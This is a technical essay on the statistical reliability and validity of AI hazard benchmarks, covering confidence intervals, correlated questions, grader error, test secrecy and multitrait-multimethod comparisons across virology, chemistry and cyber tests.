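When two models score near 50% on 101 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points, so their scores must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A true difference of 14 points would still go undetected about half the time, because the observed difference would be smaller than 14 points about as often as it was larger. The true difference would have to be about 20 points to be detected four times out of five.

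Short tests provide weak evidence that a new model is no better than existing ones, a claim developers sometimes use to argue that it adds no risk. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 Cybench challenges in at least one of ten attempts, while the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 11. These results are compatible with Meta's model being about 17 percentage points better. Meta has stronger evidence than this one comparison, because its model performed at or below the level of similar open models across many tests.

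Evaluators can make a sharper comparison when both models have answered the same questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard error for this case takes account of the correlation $r$ between the two models' results on individual questions:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed on 101 questions falls from 14 points to about 10. That is still too few questions to detect small differences reliably. Under fairly favourable assumptions, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

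All these margins treat the questions as a random sample from a larger set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The margin for the fixed questions is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty due to the choice of questions, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger set. A claim about hazard concerns the larger set. But hazard test makers don't choose questions at random. They may favour difficult questions or leave out the most dangerous ones, and the margin does not account for the resulting bias.

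### Short tests and extreme scores

On a short test, the usual 95% confidence interval, based on the normal approximation, can include impossible scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench's 39 challenges, averaged over three runs. The formula gives a margin of about ±7.4 points for this score, so the interval extends to 101.5%.

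The standard error is estimated from the observed score, so the estimate shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. A model that fails all ten tasks in a test gets an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that it can never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula when there are many independent questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true rates they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow. Meta used the bootstrap for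 its chemical and biological tests.

One of the two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate and not from the score. For an observed score $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

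GPT-5.5's interval then runs from 82% to 98%. The other method starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. After $s$ passes in $n$ questions, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. Miller recommends the usual formula, which works well with thousands of independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't say how many questions are enough to use it safely, because that depends on the test, and their alternatives perform no worse on large tests.

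A score of zero is especially easy to overinterpret. Meta gave four models ten practice machines to break into, and none of the models fully compromised any of them. If a model's true rate is $p$, its chance of failing on all ten is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A model that could break into 26% of such machines would still fail on all ten one time in twenty. Lowering the upper limit on the model's success rate from 26% to 5% would take 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

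Meta allowed ten attempts at each machine, so every model failed 100 times. If the 100 attempts had been independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be only 3%. But an agent that lacks the skill to exploit one machine's flaw will probably fail each time it tries, so the last nine failures on that machine add little information about other machines.

A narrow interval also doesn't help if the score reflects something other than the ability being tested. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused in all 117 attempts, three for each challenge. More attempts would have given a more precise estimate of its refusal rate, but not of its hacking ability.

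### Related questions and repeated runs

Questions about the same protocol or scenario tend to be right or wrong together, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions. If each group has $m$ questions and results within a group correlate at $\rho$, the test is worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated questions. For example, OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. If results within a protocol correlate at 0.5, the 156 questions are worth 78, and the margin at a score of 50% rises from ±8 to ±11 points. Larger groups have a greater effect. One part of *LABBench2* (2026), a test of biology research skills, has 20 question templates with 20 variants of each. With a correlation of only 0.3, those 400 questions are worth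 about 60, and the margin is ±13 points instead of ±5.

The correlation between related questions varies a lot from test to test, so evaluators have to estimate it from the results. When Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On another reading test it rose by only 10%. Meta's private test has 400 questions based on 60 biological protocols. Its published margins of ±4.7 to ±4.8 points are about what the simple formula gives for 400 unrelated questions. A correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same protocol would raise them to about ±8. Miller's correction for related questions is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width on such tests.

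Repeated runs are cheap, and they do remove some error. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and averaging $K$ runs reduces this part of the variance:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures its inconsistency on the same question. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $V_{\text{between}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ 1/6. On 101 questions, the margin is ±9.8 points with one run, ±7.3 with three and ±6.2 with ten. It never falls below ±5.6, however many runs the evaluator adds. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, $V_{\text{within}}$ is zero and repeated runs don't narrow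 the margin.

Two tests with the same average score can need different changes to make them more precise. NIST found that models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' scores were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more for the table test, while repeating runs would improve it more for the argument test.

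Treating repeated answers as new questions makes a score look more precise than it is. Beam's developers ran all 107 virology questions three times and pooled the results, giving 321 attempts. With 321 as the sample size, the simple formula would give a margin of ±5.5 points at a score of 50%. The correct margin would be ±7.1 under the assumptions of Miller's example, and ±9.5 for a perfectly consistent model. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, doesn't solve the problem. The model may then always get right a question it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. Miller shows that this can triple the variation between questions.

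### Whether a test can tell models apart

A margin of error describes how precisely a test measures one model. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. The most common estimate of it is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how far the items of a test agree with one another:

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{V_{\text{total}} - V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

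Here $n$ is the number of items, $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the models' total scores, and $V_{\text{items}}$ is the sum of the item variances. If the items were unrelated, $V_{\text{total}}$ would equal $V_{\text{items}}$ and alpha would be zero. When models that pass one item tend to pass the others, total scores vary more and alpha rises.

Suppose a mixed group of old and new models takes a 100-item test. The item variances add up to 20 and the total scores have a variance of 200, so alpha is 0.91. Among a few leading models, the item variances might add up to 15 and the total scores might have a variance of 20, and alpha would be only 0.25.

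The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect of making a test $k$ times as long with similar items, starting from a reliability of $r$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Doubling the test would raise the reliability among the leading models from 0.25 to 0.40. Reaching 0.80 would take a test 12 times as long, or 1,200 items, which few biosecurity teams could write. For the mixed group, even a test with only 50 items would have a reliability of 0.83.

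High internal consistency, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, doesn't establish that the items measure the intended ability. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of language models that simulate survey respondents, explains that alpha can be high because the simulated answers are strongly correlated and lack the variety of human answers. In a hazard test, alpha would also rise if one shortcut worked on many items or if groups of questions covered the same protocol.

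The leading models all score about the same on a saturated test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a test can no longer distinguish reliably among the best models. If they all score between 97% and 99% on a test of 400 questions, each score has a margin of only about ±1.4 points, but the results provide almost no evidence of the models' order. The results could still support the claim that all of the models outperform experts who average 22%. Models also can't be ranked if they all score zero. Meta's four models could not be ranked by complete break-ins on its ten practice machines, because none of them achieved any.

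### Error from graders and prompts

Open-ended tests have further sources of error, because a different grader or prompt can change the score. Generalizability theory, an extension of reliability theory, estimates the error from each source separately so that an evaluator can see which one to reduce. The table gives invented variances, in squared percentage points, for one model's score on an open-ended hazard test.

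| Source of error | 100 items, one grader, prompt and run | 400 items, one grader, prompt and run | 100 items, three graders, prompts and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Choice of grader | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Choice of prompt | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Variation between runs | 8 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Total | 33 | 18 | 19 |
| Margin | ±11 points | ±8 points | ±9 points |

Using more graders, prompts and runs improves precision here about as much as writing 300 new items, and probably costs far less. With one grader and one prompt, the total could not fall below 13, no matter how many items the test had.

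Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured these components with about 350,000 judgments by language models, though on general chat tests rather than hazard tests. On MT-Bench, where graders score each answer, reliability with a single grader from a panel of six current models could not rise above 0.798, however many items were used. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 took 18 graders with a generic scoring guide, but only 3 with MT-Bench's own instructions, which include a wider scale and some reference answers. This is a good reason to give graders expert explanations and criteria, as SecureBio's World-Class Biology test does.

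The prompt's effect on scores varies from test to test. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common kinds of prompt and found that they contributed little variance relative to other sources. Anand tested 14 models with three prompts each. Prompts accounted for 56% of the differences between these model-prompt combinations on MT-Bench, but for none on a set of items Anand had selected for telling models apart. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a hazard test is insensitive to prompts because another test was.

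Meta reports the best result from several system prompts. Some of that result may be luck, so this tends to overstate a model's typical performance. But this is still a reasonable choice for hazard testing, where evaluators want to know what a determined user could get from the model.

A test can become more precise and still be inaccurate. On a set of text summaries, Anand increased the number of items from 10 to 50 and the number of graders from one to nine. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

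### What secrecy protects and prevents

Test makers keep hazard questions secret so that attackers can't learn from them and models can't memorise the answers. Memorisation is also a concern for ordinary tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme announced in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Secrecy seems less effective at preventing saturation. In an analysis of 60 benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that keeping test sets private made little difference to saturation, while a benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted it.

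Outsiders can't judge whether a secret test's questions fit the hazard, repeat the test on another model, or find wrong answer keys. Wrong keys are a particular problem for questions with several correct statements. If experts classify each statement correctly 99% of the time, a question with eight statements has a fully correct key only 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so about eight of 101 questions would have a wrong key. A model that answered those questions correctly would lose points, and repeating the test would not correct the error. Kirgis and colleagues could find faults in half of τ-Bench's airline tasks because they could read them.

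A test maker can share the questions privately with an auditor, who can read them, answer a sample without seeing the answer key and run the test again. Everyone else still has to trust the auditor, and SecureBio thinks private sharing, even with a detailed account of the methods, reduces the problem only a little. An auditor who checks 30 of 101 questions at random and finds no wrong answers in the key can't rule out eight wrong answers in the full set. The auditor should also be independent of the people who wrote the questions. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models on SecureBio's own question sets, which is an outside check on the models but not on the questions.

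Another option is to divide the questions into matched public and private forms. Outsiders can inspect the public form, and a model that does much better on it may have memorised the answers. Comparing the scores works poorly for short tests. With 50 questions in each form, a model's two scores would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance was an unlikely explanation. The questions should also be split at random, but a hazard test maker has to keep the most dangerous ones private, so a gap between the scores could reflect a difference in content or difficulty. As with old and new items, models trained before the public form came out can help to distinguish memorisation from these differences.

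Publishing the results for each question without its text gives away much less. Each row could contain an anonymous code for the question, a code for its group, the broad step in the attack that it covers and whether the model passed on each run. Outsiders could then calculate alpha, allow for related questions and compare two models question by question. They could also look for questions that weak models pass more often than strong ones, which may have wrong answer keys. NIST similarly suggests using estimates of difficulty to identify questions that may be faulty. The results should leave out which options the models chose, since those could reveal the answer key if the questions ever leaked. Outsiders would still have to read a question to confirm that it is wrong, but the test maker could ask an auditor to start with the suspicious ones.

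### A score just below the limit

Suppose a developer plans to switch on safeguards for any model whose true rate of correct answers on a type of virology question is at least 50%. A new model answers 47 of 101 questions correctly, or 46.5%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 37% to 56%, so the result is compatible with a true rate above or below 50%. If all true rates were equally likely before the test, the model has about a 24% chance of having a true rate of at least 50%.

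The developer can mistakenly leave safeguards off for a model above the limit or switch them on for one below it. The table shows how often each mistake would happen under three rules, for models 5 points from the limit.

| Safeguards go on if the model answers | Model with a true rate of 55% goes without safeguards | Model with a true rate of 45% gets safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 51 or more of 101 questions correctly | 16% | 16% |
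| 44 or more of 101 questions correctly | 1% | 65% |
| 202 or more of 404 questions correctly | 2% | 2% |

A test four times as long greatly reduces both errors. If the developer can't get one, the choice between the first two rules depends on how bad each mistake is. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is much worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that a model is above the limit exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, which leads to the rule of 44 or more correct answers. The model with 47 would get safeguards although its score is below 50%, and so would many models that are really below the limit.

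These calculations include only the error from sampling questions. Anand's formulas are for comparing models, and a grader who is equally strict with all of them does not bias the comparison. But when a developer compares a score with a fixed limit, the same strictness could lower a dangerous model's score below that limit.

The limit may be uncertain too, especially if it comes from human scores. Meta's model scored 23.8% on the text-only VCT (experts, 22%), 31.2% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (experts, 31%) and 32.7% on a molecular biology test (experts, 33%). A rule that flagged any score at or above the experts' would flag the first two results and not the third, although the margins on the model's scores were between ±6 and ±8 points. Meta's tables list a margin of zero for the experts' figures. OpenAI used 12 experts as the comparison for TroubleshootingBench. If their scores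 had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a margin of about ±6 points.

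## Comparing hazard tests across subjects and formats

A virology test can be precise and still measure skill at multiple-choice questions more than knowledge of viruses. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the test with others that differ in format, subject or both.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out which comparisons to make. They treated every test as a combination of a trait, such as intelligence, and a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. Both affect the scores, and the differences that come from the method are method variance. Suppose that a multiple-choice virology test correlates 0.80 with a multiple-choice chemistry test. The two subjects may draw on the same ability, or some models may just be better at multiple choice, and a single correlation can't distinguish these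 explanations. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It allows four comparisons:

1. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits that share a method.
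4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the methods.

The first comparison gives convergent evidence, and the others give discriminant evidence. Few of the tests that Campbell and Fiske examined did well on all four comparisons. In one case, people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. Scores on the same subject in different forms correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, while scores on different subjects in the same form correlated at 0.63 and 0.64. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed about a fifth of the systematic variance to the form, only about a tenth to the subject, and 61% to something that all four sets of questions shared. The shared part could have been workshop experience or skill at multiple choice, which both forms used.

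### An invented matrix for hazard tests

Suppose a large group of models takes six hazard tests, one multiple-choice and one open-task test for each of virology, chemistry and cyber security. The figures in the table are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two tests of the same subject are in bold.

| | Virology, choice | Chemistry, choice | Cyber, choice | Virology, open | Chemistry, open | Cyber, open |
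|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, choice | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Chemistry, choice | 0.60 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Cyber, choice | 0.62 | 0.79 | (0.90) | | | |
| Virology, open | **0.75** | 0.39 | 0.42 | (0.82) | | |
| Chemistry, open | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.42 | 0.50 | (0.70) | |
| Cyber, open | 0.36 | 0.36 | **0.40** | 0.47 | 0.53 | (0.70) |

Subject matters more than format in these results. The virology tests correlate at 0.75 with each other, even though their formats differ. They correlate less with tests of other subjects, at 0.60 and 0.62 when both tests are multiple choice and at 0.50 and 0.47 when both use open tasks. When the subject and format both differ, the correlations are only 0.36 to 0.42.

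The multiple-choice and open chemistry tests correlate at 0.48. This is higher than the correlations of 0.36 to 0.42 between chemistry tests and tests that differ from them in both subject and format, but lower than the correlations between chemistry tests and tests of other subjects in the same format. The multiple-choice chemistry test correlates at 0.60 with multiple-choice virology and 0.79 with multiple-choice cyber security, and the open chemistry test correlates at 0.50 and 0.53 with the other open tests. A model's multiple-choice chemistry score therefore predicts its multiple-choice cyber security score better than it predicts its performance on open chemistry tasks.

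Cyber security fails even the second comparison. Its two tests correlate at 0.40, but the multiple-choice cyber test correlates at 0.42 with the open virology and open chemistry tests. An evaluator who saw only the 0.40 might report modest convergent evidence, although the matrix shows no sign that the two cyber tests share anything specific to cyber security.

In the fourth comparison, the evaluator looks at how the subjects relate to each other. Chemistry and cyber security have the highest correlation of any pair within each format, at 0.79 and 0.53. Across formats, they correlate at 0.36 and 0.42, no more than the other pairs, so their apparent closeness probably comes from the formats.

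When two tests of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both tests may be poor, one of them may measure something else, or there may be no single trait to measure. The third explanation is plausible for cyber security, because knowing facts about software flaws and exploiting a flaw may be quite different abilities. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue that a difference researchers attribute to method can be meaningful, so the matrix should treat both dimensions alike. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out an intrusion should count doing the task as part of the construct. The 0.40 is then a reason not to substitute the multiple-choice test for the open one, but it doesn't count against the open test.

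### Evidence from 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Existing benchmarks don't form a complete matrix of concepts and formats, so the team labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. Seventeen capability benchmarks fell under four labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks fell under seven, such as refusal and bias. The team then excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which scores depended on giving answers in the expected form.

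The rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label. Leaving out summarisation, the two average correlations were equal to two decimal places, so a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as a knowledge benchmark did. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, by 0.29 on average. This may be because a label such as "bias" covers several different things, rather than because the tests are bad.

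The ranks discard a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with items that are simply right or wrong. They assumed that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, one study fitted two statistical models, one assuming that an AI model has the same ability on both benchmarks and the other that it has a separate ability on each. It then compared how well they predicted held-back answers, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved this by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge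 benchmark. The gain was 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal, which should differ because a cautious model does well on one and badly on the other. The method can evidently detect a difference, but it found hardly any between reasoning and knowledge.

Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the team predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that an AI model judges. Shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for shared concept. When the team distinguished only AI-judged benchmarks from all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

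These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format. All the AI-judged benchmarks in this comparison test refusal, and only one of the ten refusal benchmarks, SGBench's multiple-choice version, uses another format, so the apparent difference between scoring methods may partly reflect the difference between refusing requests and solving problems. The SGBench version helps to separate the two. Its rankings are closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. For example, it correlates at about 0.50 with a test of law-school entrance questions. But assuming separate abilities predicted individual answers on these two tests clearly better than assuming a shared one, with a gain of 0.030, so even this case is ambiguous.

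The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison because several score both racial and gender bias. If those scores measured what they are meant to, a gender score from one benchmark should agree best with gender scores from others. Instead, race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely, by 0.72 on average. The main results also held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so old, weak models do not explain them.

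A hazard tester should therefore not take agreement between WMDP's biology and chemistry sections as evidence of a common chemical and biological hazard, because their shared multiple-choice format and shared project could also produce that agreement. Desai and colleagues found that AI-judged benchmarks differed most sharply from all others, while multiple-choice tests and free-answer tests with a fixed key were harder to tell apart. This suggests that comparing the VCT with SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, which AI models grade, would be a stricter check than comparing it with another test that has an answer key.

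### What the study can say about WMDP

Desai and colleagues labelled WMDP, one of the 56 benchmarks, "unsafe behavior", together with a test of sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and a test of whether models state preferences that could make advanced AI dangerous. A weak correlation with these two tests would point to a fault in the label and be almost no evidence about WMDP itself. WMDP's makers describe it as a measure of hazardous knowledge, and a model can know a great deal of virology without being sycophantic or stating dangerous preferences.

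The group's averages fit this reading. Benchmarks labeled unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlations were negative because a high score on these tests means unsafe behavior, and the team reversed the scores so that higher was always better. When they undid the reversal to analyze individual answers, one shared ability predicted results on unsafe-behavior and capability benchmarks nearly as well as two did (the second added 0.016). These averages cover three very different tests, so they can't show how much of the pattern comes from WMDP.

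The study's relabelling test is one way to find out. It compares the average size of a benchmark's correlations with the group it is in and with another group it might belong to. BBQ is a bias test in which the right answer often follows from reading a short passage carefully, and its correlations with reasoning benchmarks were on average 0.15 higher than those with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues did not run this test on WMDP, but they released their data, so someone else could check whether WMDP belongs with the knowledge benchmarks. It probably does, but that result would suggest only that WMDP measures some kind of knowledge, not hazardous knowledge in particular.

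Two features of the data would limit that check. First, the team gave each model a random 1,000 of WMDP's 3,668 questions, which would include about 347 on biology, 111 on chemistry and 542 on cyber security, and used a single pooled score. Second, the team counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so it could score no more than 33.4%, and the ranking would place it among models that know very little. Treating a refusal as a good result makes sense if WMDP measures behaviour, but to measure knowledge, the evaluator would have to leave such models out or test versions without safeguards.

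### Unreliable tests and too few models

With reliabilities of 0.70, two virology tests that would correlate at 0.90 without measurement error will correlate at only about 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Evaluators can reverse the calculation to estimate the correlation without error:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}}$$

In the invented matrix, the open tests are less reliable than the multiple-choice ones, which could make agreement across formats look worse than it is. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two chemistry tests from 0.48 to 0.60. But it also raises the correlation between multiple-choice chemistry and multiple-choice cyber security from 0.79 to 0.88, so chemistry still fails the third comparison. Without this check, an evaluator might attribute an effect of format to the open test's low reliability.

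The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the evaluator sets them too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1. Marsh and colleagues prefer to split each test into several parts and estimate the error and the correlations together, which also lets them test whether one correlation is really larger than another. They illustrate the method with data from 18,047 school students, whereas hazard testers have a few dozen AI models at best. Complex statistical models of traits and methods often fail to produce usable estimates even with much more data than that.

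With so few models, even a simple correlation is very uncertain. To calculate an interval for it, statisticians first transform the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE}_z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.80 across 12 independent models, $z$ is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.33. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.94. If the invented matrix came from 12 models, the interval for the two virology tests would run from 0.31 to 0.93. That range contains every other correlation in the table, so all the conclusions about virology, chemistry and cyber security would be guesses.

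The comparisons also concern differences between correlations, which are harder to establish than the correlations themselves. The virology tests correlate at 0.75 with each other, and the multiple-choice virology test correlates at 0.62 with the multiple-choice cybersecurity test. A sample would need roughly 100 independent models for a gap of that size to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Models from the same family resemble each other, which adds to the uncertainty. If 12 models from a few families provided only as much information as seven independent ones, the interval around 0.80 would widen to between 0.12 and 0.97. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from only 31 families and calculated their intervals by resampling whole families. This accounts for the added uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

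Testing many similar leading models wouldn't fix the problem, because a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. Campbell and Fiske warned that the distortion is worse if the range is narrower on some traits than on others. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. If the same five models differed widely on hacking challenges, the matrix could make the cyber tests look valid and the biology tests look worthless just because the models differed more in cyber ability.

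### The data for a real matrix

No published matrix appears to cross several hazard subjects with several formats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, finds that the construct validity of biosecurity tests has often not been established. Comparisons with related tests are uncommon across AI generally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that 35.2% of the benchmark papers it reviewed compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Such comparisons alone provide only convergent evidence.

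Most full matrices for language models are either proposals or cover subjects other than hazards. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) suggests using direct, paraphrased and translated questions as the methods. Paraphrasing changes too little for a hazard test, because agreement between nearly identical methods is closer to reliability than to validity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a matrix, but it compares a new personality questionnaire with an established one, so both methods are self-reports.

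Meta's tests of its Code World Model (CWM) and three other open models come closest to a hazard matrix. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores on all three WMDP sections, Cybench and BioLP-Bench. BioLP-Bench is an open-ended test in which models look for the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. The report has no open-ended chemistry test, so one cell of the matrix is empty.

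| Test | Format | Models from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple choice | Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder, CWM |
| WMDP, chemistry | Multiple choice | Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder, CWM |
| WMDP, cyber | Multiple choice | Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, CWM, gpt-oss-120b |
| BioLP-Bench | Open answers | gpt-oss-120b, CWM, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder |
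| Cybench | Hacking challenges | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and CWM (tied), Llama 4 Maverick |

WMDP's biology and chemistry sections rank the models identically, a rank correlation of 1. The two cyber tests rank them in nearly opposite orders (−0.95), and the two biology tests have a correlation of 0. BioLP-Bench and Cybench, which share neither a subject nor a multiple-choice format, correlate at 0.63. Four models are too few to conclude from this pattern that format matters more than subject. For example, Llama 4 Maverick leads gpt-oss-120b on WMDP's biology section by 0.1 points, or about one of its 1,273 questions. If those two models had swapped places, the correlation between the biology tests would have been 0.4.

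For a convincing matrix, the evaluator would need to run every test on the same versions of many models, from many families and with a wide range of ability. Each subject would need at least two very different formats, because two DNA-sequence tests that models can solve from the length of the sequence would agree without measuring biology. Campbell and Fiske recommended including traits that should be unrelated, so the evaluator might add history in both formats. The evaluator would also need results for individual items and repeated runs to estimate reliability. Expert reviews and studies with human participants would be hard to include because, as Ho and Berg point out, benchmarks are the only biological evaluations that allow easy numerical comparisons between companies.

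SecureBio has the most useful biology data. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, with more than a dozen measures, including multiple-choice and agentic tests. But it has no chemistry or cyber tests for comparison, and several of the question sets are private. Refusals also distort the scores. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests, so their corrected scores are based only on the questions they answered. Developers can avoid this problem by testing versions without safeguards, and they have results in biology, chemistry and cyber, but each developer has such versions only of its own models.

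A hazard test maker could already run a smaller study. Of the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested, 43 are open, so the test maker could run secret questions on them without sending the questions to another company. It could then compare the results with the scores that Desai and colleagues released for knowledge, reasoning and other subjects. Many of these models are far too weak for the hardest open-ended tasks, so the study would work better for written virology questions than for designing DNA or breaking into a server.

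## Separating hazardous capability from general ability

If a new set of secret virology questions correlated at 0.80 with an established virology test, this would be weak convergent evidence, because AI benchmarks on unrelated subjects often correlate just as strongly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations (some of them the same model at different reasoning settings) on 12 benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge and scientific coding to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. An evaluator should therefore expect a correlation of about 0.80 even if neither virology test measures anything specific to virology.

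Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, more so than people do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests across 591 models, and put the human average at about 0.45 to 0.50. Discriminant evidence is therefore harder to get for an AI benchmark than for a human test, because models' scores on tests of different abilities track each other more closely.

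### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many tests. With a single factor, it assumes that a model's standardised score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $g$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading, or how strongly the factor affects the test, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test, including measurement error. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and nothing else connects them, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor, which is 81% for the first test.

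The software estimates the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If one factor leaves large correlations unexplained, the analyst adds another. A common stopping rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor from a table of random numbers of the same size. Different rules can give different numbers of factors for the same data.

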